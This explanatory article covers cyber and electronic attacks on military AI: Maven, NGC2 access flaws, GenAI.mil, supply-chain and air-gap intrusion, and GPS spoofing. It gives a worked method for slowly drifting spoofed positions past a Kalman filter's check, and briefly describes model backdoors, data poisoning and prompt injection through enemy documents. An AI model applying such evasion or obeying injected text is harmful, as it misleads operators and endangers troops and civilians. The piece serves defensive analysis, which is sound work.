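# Cyber Attacks on the Perception, Data and Decisions of Military AI Systems

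## What are intelligent military systems, and what does it mean to compromise one?

An intelligent military system is a machine or program that interprets data and chooses or recommends actions with some independence from its operator. Armed forces use such systems to fly drones, pick out vehicles in satellite images and sort reports for commanders. Besides attacking these systems physically, an enemy can compromise them, which means reading their data, stopping them from working, or causing them to produce wrong answers that their users still trust. Methods include breaking into software, transmitting false radio signals and changing how an object looks to a camera.

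Some intelligent systems are vehicles or sensors that act in the physical world, such as a drone that holds its course when the radio link drops, or a ground sensor that classifies a vibration as a truck. Others are decision-support systems, software that gathers and ranks information or proposes actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that debates about "military AI" go wrong by lumping such systems together, because a criticism of one kind often does not apply to another. Attacks on one kind often do not work on another either. An enemy can fool a drone through its antenna or camera, while a decision-support system may have neither and depends on what other machines and people send it.

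Decision-support systems date from the 1970s, when developers wrote their rules by hand as long decision trees. Machine learning has since replaced much of that hand-coding with training on data. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) lists several systems now in wartime use, including Ukraine's Delta and Kropyva, which pool battlefield sensor data, and Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which generate targeting recommendations.

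### The Maven Smart System

The US military's main example is the Maven Smart System. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system works. In 2024 the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and people review the labels. When a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, taking account of time, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same screen. Large language models, programs trained on vast amounts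 of text, let analysts question the system in ordinary English and ask for possible courses of action.

Use of the Maven Smart System grew quickly in 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September, and that another said the system had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. In October, the Marine Corps made Maven available to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

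The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. Before that, people carried detections from one system to the next by hand. CSIS notes that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. But when people moved the data by hand, more of them saw each piece of information on its way to a decision, and any of them might have noticed something odd. On a shared platform, one false entry can also reach many screens.

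### From sensor reading to decision

Suppose a reconnaissance drone watches a bridge. A decision-support system ranks the drone's reports alongside reports from elsewhere, and an operator uses the ranking to decide whether a supply convoy may cross.

The drone starts with brightness values from its camera and radio signals from navigation satellites. Perception turns these sensor readings into an estimate of where the drone is and what is around it, such as "two armoured vehicles, 300 metres east of the bridge". The drone works out the vehicles' position from its own, so if it is wrong about where it is, it will also be wrong about where they are.

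The report then joins the stored data, which includes maps, earlier sightings, the positions of friendly units and the convoy's timetable. The decision-support system uses this data to estimate the report's decision relevance, meaning how much it should affect the choice at hand. Two armoured vehicles beside the bridge an hour before the convoy arrives belong at the top of the list, but probably wouldn't if they were forty kilometres away. Some such selection is unavoidable. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery.

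The system uses the reports it has selected to form a recommendation (hold the convoy) and sends it in a message to the operator, who decides what to do. The operator may also send the drone back for another look, in which case the whole sequence repeats with new readings.

After the perception step, nobody checks the bridge itself unless the operator does so or opens the original video. The ranking software works from the drone's report, and the operator works from the ranked list. An early mistake therefore reaches the operator in the same format as a correct report, with the same kind of label and confidence score.

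### How a model learns, and how people then use it

Perception, and increasingly ranking, relies on a model, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The function is y = f(x, θ), where x is the input (such as an image), θ is the set of parameters, and y is the output (a label and a score). During training, developers run the model on examples for which people have already supplied the right answer. A program measures the model's error, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the developers fix θ and put the model to use. The model then receives new inputs, for which nobody supplies the right answer, and returns the label with the highest score.

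For Project Maven, people labelled at least 4 million images of warships and other military objects, according to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*. The resulting model recognises a warship using parameters that worked on those images, not a written definition. On an image unlike them, it can be badly wrong and still return a high score. *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* (Kott and Stump, 2019) describes this gap between training and the field. Pictures in ImageNet, the labelled collection that helped launch modern image recognition, have one main object each, while battlefield data has many half-hidden objects and ambiguous detections.

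The formula also shows where an attacker can intervene. Changing x causes an error on that input. Changing the training examples, which is called data poisoning, produces a faulty θ that can cause repeated errors. An intruder who reaches the model's files can change θ directly.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers describe harm to information in terms of three properties, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines in its glossary entry for *information security*. Confidentiality means keeping access and disclosure within authorised limits. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and it includes authenticity, so that a report comes from the drone listed as its source. Availability means timely and reliable access. An enemy who watches the drone's video breaches confidentiality, one who changes "two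 armoured vehicles" to "two farm trucks" in its report violates integrity, and one who jams its radio link removes availability.

These properties carry over to machine learning, with misuse added. Vassilev, in a presentation for NIST, lists the attacker's goals as availability breakdown, integrity violation, privacy compromise and misuse. Misuse means getting around the restrictions that the owner of a generative system has placed on it.

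The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2025), in its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, calls confidentiality and integrity "often the primary security objectives" for AI systems, and adds that availability matters too because troops need information on time. The security writer Bruce Schneier puts more weight on integrity, arguing in *The Age of Integrity* (2025) that most attacks against AI systems are integrity attacks. His examples are stickers that make a driving system misread a road sign and prompt injection, in which a language model follows text it was given to read as if it were an instruction. In both cases, the model cannot tell legitimate data from malicious input.

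For decisions, a further reason to rank integrity first is that corrupted information misleads the operator's own judgement. If the drone's link goes dead, the operator sees a blank window and can send a patrol or delay the convoy. If the enemy is secretly watching the video, the operator may never find out, and the enemy may use it to plan an ambush, but the picture of the bridge is still correct. If the information is corrupted, the software still runs, the link stays up and the map refreshes, but the convoy drives onto a bridge that the system has wrongly marked as clear. The usual health checks would miss this because they test whether components are running. People may also trust a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, a tendency called automation bias, which makes a plausible error harder to catch.

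Wrong information can pass through a working system without any attacker. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US officials confirmed American involvement to the press, and that media reports attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Maven supported the bombardment that day, and former officials said that AI systems in the war had largely performed as programmed. Minab is not evidence of a cyber attack, and a stale database entry is not an integrity violation under NIST's definition, because nobody has improperly altered it. But a stale entry and a forged one can look identical on a screen, so a procedure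 that accepts one without checking it would probably accept the other.

### What the attacker can touch

The most useful way to sort attacks on these systems is by what the attacker needs to reach. A cyber intrusion is unauthorised access to a system's software, data or links. The intruder might enter through a maintenance laptop or a supplier's update, and can then read, change or block whatever that access permits. An electronic attack doesn't require such access. The attacker sends radio or other signals at a receiver or sensor, either to drown out the real signal (jamming) or to substitute a counterfeit that the receiver accepts as genuine (spoofing). An adversarial example is an input that the attacker has altered to make the model produce a wrong output. On a battlefield, the attacker can do this by altering the scene itself, for instance with a pattern on a vehicle's roof, without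 touching a drone's software or radio.

These categories of attack overlap. A forged command sent over the drone's data link arrives by radio, as a jamming signal does, but if the drone obeys it, the attacker gains the kind of control an intruder wants. A spoofed navigation signal enters through the antenna and ends up as a false position in the decision-support system's database, where it is hard to distinguish from tampering. Intrusion can also make the other methods easier, since an enemy who has stolen a copy of the drone's vision model can test patterns on it at leisure. Data poisoning may not require a break-in if developers collect training images from public sources that the enemy can contribute to. Vassilev therefore describes attackers on machine learning by what they can do: control the training set, the model or the source code, or only send the model queries.

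A defender still benefits from identifying what the attacker altered, because different attacks need different defenses. Encrypting the data link does not stop someone from painting a roof to fool a vision model, and a model that resists this trick offers no protection against an intruder who can edit its reports.

### The Internet of Battle Things

Much of this view of the problem appeared in papers that Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory wrote with colleagues between 2016 and 2019. The work began with a planning meeting that the laboratory held in November 2015. *The Internet of Battle Things* (Kott, Swami and West, 2016), an account of that meeting, describes a future in which sensors, munitions, vehicles, robots and wearable devices all communicate on one network. A large city might have perhaps a million devices per square kilometre, many of them belonging to civilians.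 Kott, Swami and West expected such networks to dominate warfare in 20 to 30 years.

Their central claim was that human attention would be a tighter limit than communications bandwidth. The participants guessed that the network would have to condense its data by a factor of about 10¹⁵ before anyone could use it. Surplus information was therefore a danger in its own right, because it could prompt a soldier to take an action with a worse outcome than if the soldier had never received it. Kott (2018), in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, put this more bluntly: "Unless information is useful, it does more harm than good."

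Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, told an interviewer in March 2026 that before such tools, analysts spent 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it, according to CSIS. Software now does much of the assembling and the first round of selection. This reduces analysts' workload, but an enemy who can influence the selection can also influence what analysts think about.

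The papers changed emphasis on which threat was worst. In 2016 Kott and colleagues listed physical attack, jamming, eavesdropping and malware, and "perhaps most importantly" the enemy's attack on human cognition. They added that soldiers who merely suspect the network is compromised will use it less well, even if they are mistaken. By 2018 Kott considered malware perhaps the worst threat, because hostile software planted on friendly machines could feed false information to every machine and person nearby. Kott proposed installing software agents on each device to hunt for it. Both rankings are judgements by experts setting a research agenda, and neither paper reports an experiment that compares the threats. The two positions also overlap, since planted malware is one way to deceive a soldier.

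The 2016 paper also explains why such deception is difficult to detect. An obvious defence is a program that learns what normal traffic looks like and flags anomalies, but Kott and colleagues objected that a patient enemy can teach the program a false normal and then act within it. If the enemy drives two trucks past the bridge every morning for a month, two trucks carrying soldiers on the thirty-first day raise no alarm. Kott and colleagues hoped that using many sensors of different kinds would help, because the enemy would find it hard to keep a lie consistent across all of them. With only one drone over the bridge, there is little to contradict the lie. Even if a second source does see the soldiers, its report helps the operator only if the decision-support system ranks it high enough to be read.

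## How does an intruder get into a military AI system?

An intruder needs access to the software before they can edit a drone's reports or change how a decision-support system ranks them. They can get it in many ways, because a military AI system runs code from many suppliers, exchanges data with other systems and depends on people to maintain and operate it. What the intruder can do next depends on where they got in. Someone who gets into the drone watching the bridge can alter what it perceives, while someone who gets into the headquarters software can alter the record of what every drone has reported.

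### Suppliers and software updates

Armed forces buy much of their software from companies that keep updating it after delivery. An intruder who breaks into one of these companies can hide hostile code in an update, which customers then install because they trust the supplier. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, intruders hid code in updates to a widely used network-management program. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reported that the attackers erased signs of their presence and kept their access for months. The office added that flaws in commercial products increasingly affect the military because it relies on those products too.

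A supplier's update can affect any step between sensor and decision, depending on what the product does. A corrupted update to the vision software could make every drone that uses it miss a certain vehicle, and one to the map database could put a bridge in the wrong place.

Even a legitimate update can give an intruder a way in. Route Fifty's *DOD systems tougher to crack, but still at risk* (2019) reports that older weapons had been considered safe because of their age, but DOT&E's testers found possible routes into them through updates that were not part of the original design. Without updates, however, known flaws stay in place. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that officials from one weapon programme said they were supposed to install security fixes within 21 days, but that fully testing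 a fix could take months. According to the same report, some deployed weapons can receive fixes only when they return to particular locations.

### Open-source libraries and downloaded models

AI developers rarely write all their own code. They download open-source libraries, which are ready-made software that anyone may use, and they often start from a model that someone else has trained. An attacker who takes over a library maintainer's account can add hostile code that thousands of projects then download. Weapons are exposed too, because many rely on commercial and open-source software and inherit its flaws, as GAO noted.

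Some model files can contain code that runs when the model is loaded, which gives the attacker the same access as any other malicious program. A file without malicious code can still contain a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The backdoor is in the model's parameters, which are numbers rather than code, so a scanner that looks for malicious code would miss it. On the drone, this kind of backdoor would affect only the perception step, so the drone would fly and report normally until the trigger came into view.

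Attackers targeted open-source AI in 2026 just as large technology companies were embracing it (Tucker, 2026, *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it*). Security specialists expected the race to find and patch holes to go on "forever". Military testers now recommend cyber assessments of supply chains and of "software factories", the facilities where programmers build and release military software (DOT&E, 2026, *FY 2025 Annual Report*).

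### Systems that are not on the internet

Many military systems are air-gapped, meaning they have no direct connection to the internet, but they still need data from outside. A drone, for example, needs new maps, mission plans and software fixes, which somebody loads from a laptop, a disc or a USB stick. An intruder can infect the maintenance laptop while it is online and wait for a technician to carry the code to the drone. Once there, the code exposes the drone's perception and any data stored on board. It may be unable to contact the intruder, however, so it has to work without further instructions, and whoever writes it needs to know the target well.

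An air gap can also be incomplete. GAO found that some weapons connect to other equipment, such as electrical systems, that may be online. It was responding to several programme officials who said their weapons were safer than other systems because they typically had no direct internet connection. GAO's report cites a civilian example from 2015, in which researchers entered a Jeep Cherokee through an internet-connected component and reached the car's internal network, where they could shut off the engine and control the brakes.

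Intruders can also gain access by physically entering a military site. In fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), DOT&E's cyber programme ran nine missions to test the physical security of military sites. At multiple facilities, the test teams found weaknesses that gave them a way to attack the network.

### Radio

A drone that takes commands by radio has to process each incoming signal before its software can decide whether to reject it. If that software has a flaw, a specially built signal may not only jam or deceive the receiver but also let the sender into the machine. GAO listed radio and radar receivers among the less obvious ways into a weapon. DOT&E reported that "relatively simple" cyber attacks by radio caused critical mission disruptions in fiscal 2023. It has since run events on the weaknesses of transponders, which broadcast an aircraft's identity, and of the data links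 that carry tactical messages. An intruder who comes in by radio reaches the messages between machines first and may be able to forge them. A flaw deeper in the receiver could expose the drone's other software.

### Stolen credentials and insiders

An intruder who logs in with a stolen password can see and change whatever the account's owner could. With an analyst's account, they might relabel the armoured vehicles by the bridge or mark the drone's report as already dealt with, which would corrupt the stored data and the ranking that depends on it. Passwords can be easy to steal for someone already inside the system. GAO described a weapon system that limited what each user could do but sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

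Insiders already have accounts. The Pentagon distinguishes them from "near-siders", who have no account but can physically reach the equipment, such as visitors touring a warship. One system in GAO's review kept out remote attackers but did not stop insiders or near-siders.

An intruder who gets into one military command's network can often reach others, because commands give one another's users and machines access. Route Fifty reported that red teams, people authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, have used these trusted links to move from one command's network to another. In fiscal 2025, red teams used their access at some commands to prepare attacks on others elsewhere in the world.

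### Captured hardware

An enemy who recovers a crashed drone can study it for as long as they like. If they can read its memory, they can copy the vision model and test disguises against it, and a disguise that works could fool every drone that uses the same model. They may also recover the keys that protect its radio messages, which would let them read or forge traffic until the owner cancels those keys. Encrypting the drone's storage helps, but a drone that has to start up by itself in the field must carry some means of decrypting its data, and the enemy can search for it.

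### What government testers found

GAO's 2018 report, the best-known public account of how these routes work in practice, reviewed the results of cybersecurity tests that the Pentagon ran on weapons between 2012 and 2017. It found that nearly all the major programmes tested had flaws that could make the weapon's mission fail. In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official objected that such times mean little, since a determined enemy could spend months trying. Several teams got in with default passwords they found on the internet, which nobody had changed when installing commercial or open-source software.

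Once inside, one team of testers watched the operators' screens live and could manipulate the system. Another displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Multiple teams could copy, change or delete data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes.

For decision-support systems, the results on detection matter most, because operators who dismiss crashes and alarms are unlikely to spot a changed database entry. One team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing, and another was not detected despite being deliberately "noisy". When testers rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. On another system, the intrusion alarm worked but was always red, so people ignored it.

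The people responsible already knew about some of these weaknesses. One programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws that an earlier assessment had found, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again.

GAO's report may overstate the danger, because the weapons were still in development and their makers may have fixed some flaws before troops received them. Programme officials also dismissed some results as unrealistic. But the report may also understate the danger, because the testers mostly used simple or moderately advanced techniques and had little time, in one case only 41 hours. They did not test for counterfeit parts, and in one case they were not allowed to test the contractor's own network. GAO concluded that the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total, which seems right given how little effort the testers needed.

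DOT&E's newest figures are somewhat better. Of the 12 systems whose survivability it could judge in fiscal 2025, it rated six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, mainly because of weaknesses to cyber attack. Over the previous nine years it had rated only 40 of 132 survivable, or 30 percent. Twelve systems are too few to show a trend, and survivability covers other threats besides cyber attack. DOT&E also said that red teams were finding it harder to break into military networks and stay there. This suggests that defences are improving, although DOT&E added that the red teams need more resources.

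The same report warns that cloud services have concentrated the cyber risks of several missions on shared infrastructure. As with Maven, a break-in that would once have affected one mission may now affect many.

These ratings give little information about AI models themselves. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E's cyber programme was still developing ways to test the models, and held three working groups to review the available methods and tools. A weapon can therefore pass its cyber tests without anyone checking whether its vision model contains a backdoor.

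Oversight has also become more limited. In June 2026, GAO reported that staff cuts since May 2025 "constrain the depth and breadth" of DOT&E's work, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Remaining staff told GAO they now cover more weapons, often outside their field, and that expertise in electronic warfare is scarce. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* notes that GAO identified a risk of undocumented shortfalls but did not confirm any case of a weapon reaching troops with a hidden flaw.

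Office systems have gaps too. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) reviewed 24 of the Pentagon's business programmes and found that two had no strategy for reducing cyber threats. These gaps matter to weapons because office systems sometimes share networks with weapon systems.

### The Army's Next Generation Command and Control

The clearest recent case is the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. Anduril said it had one working in a battlefield test eight weeks later.

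On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype of Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system, called it "very high risk" in an internal memo. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), the memo said that any authorised user could open every application and all data, whatever their security clearance. The platform kept no log of what users did. The Army also could not verify that the software was secure, because outside companies had supplied applications that had not gone through its security assessments. One application had 25 high-severity flaws, and three others each had more than 200 unassessed flaws.

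Together, these problems could have let an intruder with one stolen password open data from across the battlefield, and without logs, investigators would have struggled to establish which account had done what. Chiulli warned that an enemy could gain lasting, undetectable access. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the memo also blamed "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

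The Army and the companies disputed the memo's account on different grounds. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot" and said that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, but that doesn't address how the whole system controlled access. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and fixing flaws. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, Army officials said the fixes allowed an experiment on 15 September to go ahead without delay.

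Ten days is enough time to switch on logging or restrict accounts, but little time to assess more than 600 flaws in three applications, so the Army may have fixed the worst problems first. The public evidence that the repairs worked comes mostly from the Army and the companies themselves.

By August 2026, NGC2 had grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). An Army official said that every application now undergoes code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before use. During one test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether an intruder had compromised it. This is an improvement on a platform with no logs, but an enemy who learned what triggers the isolation might use it to remove an application that soldiers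 need.

The Army also had to weigh security against convenience. Soldiers using an earlier version of the tablet software had to type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, and commanders pushed the vendors to replace this with a single login and further checks in the background. Some soldiers kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use the tablets. The Army has since declared the system ready to scale and asked for $4 billion for fiscal 2027 to continue testing and building it. An official argued in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* that "not moving fast enough" is the biggest risk to national defence.

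NGC2's open access conflicted with the Pentagon's zero trust policy, which requires networks to check every request as if intruders were already inside. According to DOT&E, years of tests support that assumption. The Pentagon wants zero trust in its weapon systems by 2035 (Breaking Defense, 2025), so many weapons will probably operate without it for years.

### Commercial models on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial language models. It launched in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. At the end of August 2026, the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon has cleared Grok for sensitive but unclassified information.

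The platform's main weakness is the data that staff store on it. They can keep "persistent projects" and reusable playbooks there, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. An intruder with one stolen account might therefore find months of someone's uploaded files, drafts and questions in one place. This material can be useful even if none of it is secret. For example, a convoy timetable, a list of spare parts and a leave roster can together reveal that a unit is about to move.

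*The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, says GenAI.mil has more than 1.7 million users. It argues that more users, passwords, stored projects and software connections give intruders more ways in, and that people grow careless with a tool they chat to every day. It cites research finding that people often disclose more to conversational programs than to other people or to questionnaires. The piece doesn't identify any breach of GenAI.mil, nor does it consider that staff without an approved tool might paste the same material into a public chatbot, where the military has less control over it. Still, it is right that users can be careless with a model even when it is cleared for sensitive data.

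An attacker can also get in through a language model, without a password. If an analyst asks the model to summarise a document written by an enemy, the document may contain a prompt injection, which is text meant to make the model follow the enemy's instructions. The harm depends on the model's permissions. If it can only write a summary, it may mislead one reader, but if it can search files or send messages, it could leak data or spread the error.

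### AI tools that find software flaws

AI models can read a program's code, look for mistakes and check whether they are exploitable, work that used to require scarce specialists. Attackers and defenders can both use this ability. In June 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described models such as Anthropic's Mythos as a category of "cyber weapons" and said their makers had a responsibility to be careful with them (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). The same week, the White House issued an executive order setting up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity.

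Companies also present these models as tools for defence. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) mentions the company's work with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to help network defenders. DOT&E also lists AI-enhanced software among the improvements that military red teams need to imitate advanced enemies.

Defenders have one clear advantage because they can examine their own code before anyone else sees it. In a case like NGC2, a model could help pick out the flaws that matter from hundreds of possible ones. But an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to fix each serious one, test the fix and install it on every machine. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. GAO gives the example of the credit agency Equifax, which lost the personal data of over 145 million people in 2017 to attackers who used a flaw for which a fix had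 been published two months earlier.

AI speeds up finding flaws much more than it speeds up fixing them. A company can update a web server within hours, but a drone that receives new software only when it returns to a particular base remains vulnerable until then, even if its makers found the flaw quickly.

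## How do false signals mislead a machine about its position and surroundings?

An enemy who cannot get into a drone's software can still mislead the drone, because its sensors respond to whatever signals reach them. Satellite navigation is usually the easiest target. The satellites are some 20,000 kilometres away, and their signals arrive so weak that stray transmissions from a television tower or a laptop can override them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* quotes the surveying professor Andrew Dempster, who gave this warning at a 2011 conference.

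### How a drone works out its position

A satellite receiver works by measuring time. Each satellite of GPS, the American system, broadcasts its own position and the exact moment of sending. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. For satellite i, the measured distance is

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cb

where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position, c is the speed of light and b is the error in the receiver's clock. The position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. A timing error of one microsecond changes a distance by 300 metres. To spoof the receiver, an attacker transmits imitations of the satellite signals with the timing slightly wrong, and the receiver calculates whatever position fits them.

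The drone also carries accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure how it speeds up and turns. It can add up these movements from a known starting point to estimate its position without any outside signal that an enemy could jam. But small errors also add up, so a steady accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the position out by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 kilometres after ten.

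Drones therefore combine the two, usually with a version of the Kalman filter, a method that the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. At each update, the filter uses the motion sensors to predict the drone's position. It then subtracts this prediction from the satellite reading to get the residual. If the residual is larger than a set limit, the filter discards the reading and keeps the prediction. Otherwise it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading:

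new estimate = prediction + gain × residual

The gain is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single reading can move the estimate.

### How a slow false signal gets through

Suppose ordinary noise gives the residuals a standard deviation of 5 metres, the rejection limit is 15 metres and the gain is 0.2. About 99.7 percent of genuine readings then pass. If an attacker suddenly shifts the satellite position by 100 metres, the residual is about 100 metres, so the filter discards the reading.

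A patient attacker instead starts the false position at the drone's true one and moves it by 1 metre per update. The first false reading produces an average residual of 1 metre, and the filter corrects its estimate by a fifth of that, or 0.2 metres. Because the estimate lags behind the false signal, the residual grows until the average correction is also 1 metre per update. Since each correction is a fifth of the residual, the residual settles at an average of 5 metres.

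| Update | False signal's offset | Average residual | Error in the drone's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 m | 1.0 m | 0.2 m |
| 10 | 10 m | 4.5 m | 6.4 m |
| 25 | 25 m | 5.0 m | 21 m |
| 300 | 300 m | 5.0 m | 296 m |

Noise still varies around that 5-metre average, but it pushes a residual past the limit only about 2 percent of the time, so the filter accepts nearly all the false readings. With one update per second, the drone's position estimate is almost 300 metres off after five minutes. If the false signal drifts west, the drone reports two armoured vehicles on the bridge when they are 300 metres east of it. According to The Christian Science Monitor, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory described this kind of attack in 2003, saying the attacker would "gradually walk the target to a false position".

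The filter misses the attack because it checks each reading separately. Averaging 25 residuals reveals it. If the noise in each residual is independent, with a standard deviation of 5 metres, the average has a standard deviation of 5/√25 = 1 metre. An average of 5 metres is then five standard deviations from zero and almost certainly not chance. Even the first 25 residuals of the attack, while the lag is still building, average 4.2 metres, so a check at that point would catch the attack when the estimate was 21 metres off.

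Forging satellite signals more cleverly does not remove this trace. Each accepted reading moves the estimate by only a fifth of its residual, so shifting the drone by 300 metres takes residuals that add up to about 1,500 metres in the same direction. But the attacker can spread them over many updates. A drift of 0.2 metres per update produces an average residual of 1 metre, which can't be reliably distinguished from noise by averaging 25 residuals. Averaging 625 would reveal it, but by then the drone would be about 124 metres off. Many filters also correct automatically for faulty motion sensors, which can cause the same small, steady residual, so they may treat a slow attack as a sensor error and adjust to it.

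Jamming can let a false signal cause a larger jump in a drone's estimated position. Without satellite readings, the drone's prediction becomes less certain, and most practical filters widen the rejection limit to match, because the drone might otherwise reject the genuine signal when it returns. A false signal that arrives first is checked against the same wider limit.

### Stray drones in the Baltic

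The largest body of recent public evidence comes from the countries around the Baltic Sea. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) quotes Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, as saying that Russia had 36 spoofing antennas in May 2026, up from three in early 2025. They are in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland. Kuliesius said they could reach 450 kilometres but did not explain how this was measured. Russia has often denied such accusations. However, anyone nearby can see some of the effects. In the Lithuanian port of Klaipėda, online bus timetables rely on GPS to track the buses and stop working when interference spikes. Mobile networks near Kaliningrad also deteriorate, notably when Ukrainian drones are attacking Russia.

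Lithuania says Russia uses spoofing to divert Ukrainian strike drones into NATO airspace, according to *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026). On 7 May, one hit an oil depot in Latvia and exploded. On 19 May, a Romanian F-16 shot down another over Estonia, which Livingstone describes as the first time an allied jet had downed a drone believed to be Ukrainian. The shootdown happened during heavy Russian spoofing and jamming, according to *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (Estonian Defence Forces, 2026). The Latvian National Armed Forces relayed Estonia's assessment that the drone had most likely left its route because of electronic interference.

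The incursions continued into the autumn. Myronyshena (2026) reports in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* that on 1 September one drone flew towards the Estonian city of Narva but turned back before the border, and another crossed into south-eastern Estonia about half an hour later. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on the night before 11 November.

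Estonia's summary is more cautious than Lithuania's about why the drones strayed. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports that six of the 39 fell on Estonian territory. Defence Minister Martin Herem said possible causes included mistakes in setting the routes and electronic or physical interference by Russian air defences. He had no confirmed explanation for a drone that reached Estonia on 11 November after crossing Lithuania and Latvia. Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against Russian targets near Estonia in the same period, so only a small share strayed into the country.

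A ground transmitter probably can't interfere with low-flying drones from 450 kilometres away. Navigation signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the Earth's curvature blocks them from reaching distant targets close to the ground. An antenna on a 100-metre mast can reach an airliner at an altitude of 10 kilometres from about 450 kilometres away, but it can reach a drone at 100 metres from only about 80. Narva is well over 500 kilometres from Kaliningrad, so if Russian interference diverted the drones near Narva, it probably came from closer transmitters.

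Spoofing or jamming probably pushed some of the drones off course, given the timing and the interference that Estonia recorded. The evidence that Russia chose where they went is much weaker. Steering a drone to a particular oil depot takes far more control than pushing it off course, and wreckage alone may not show which happened.

### The disputed capture of the RQ-170

In December 2011, Iran displayed an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American stealth drone that the CIA had used for surveillance. The drone looked largely intact, and Iran and the United States gave conflicting accounts of how Iran had got it.

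An Iranian engineer, whom The Christian Science Monitor did not name, said that Iranian specialists first jammed the drone's communications links, which forced it onto autopilot. In the engineer's account, they then sent false GPS signals so that the drone landed in Iran while its navigation system showed it at its base in Afghanistan. The engineer said that they didn't have to break into its remote controls, and that its underside was damaged because the landing site and the base differed in height by a few metres.

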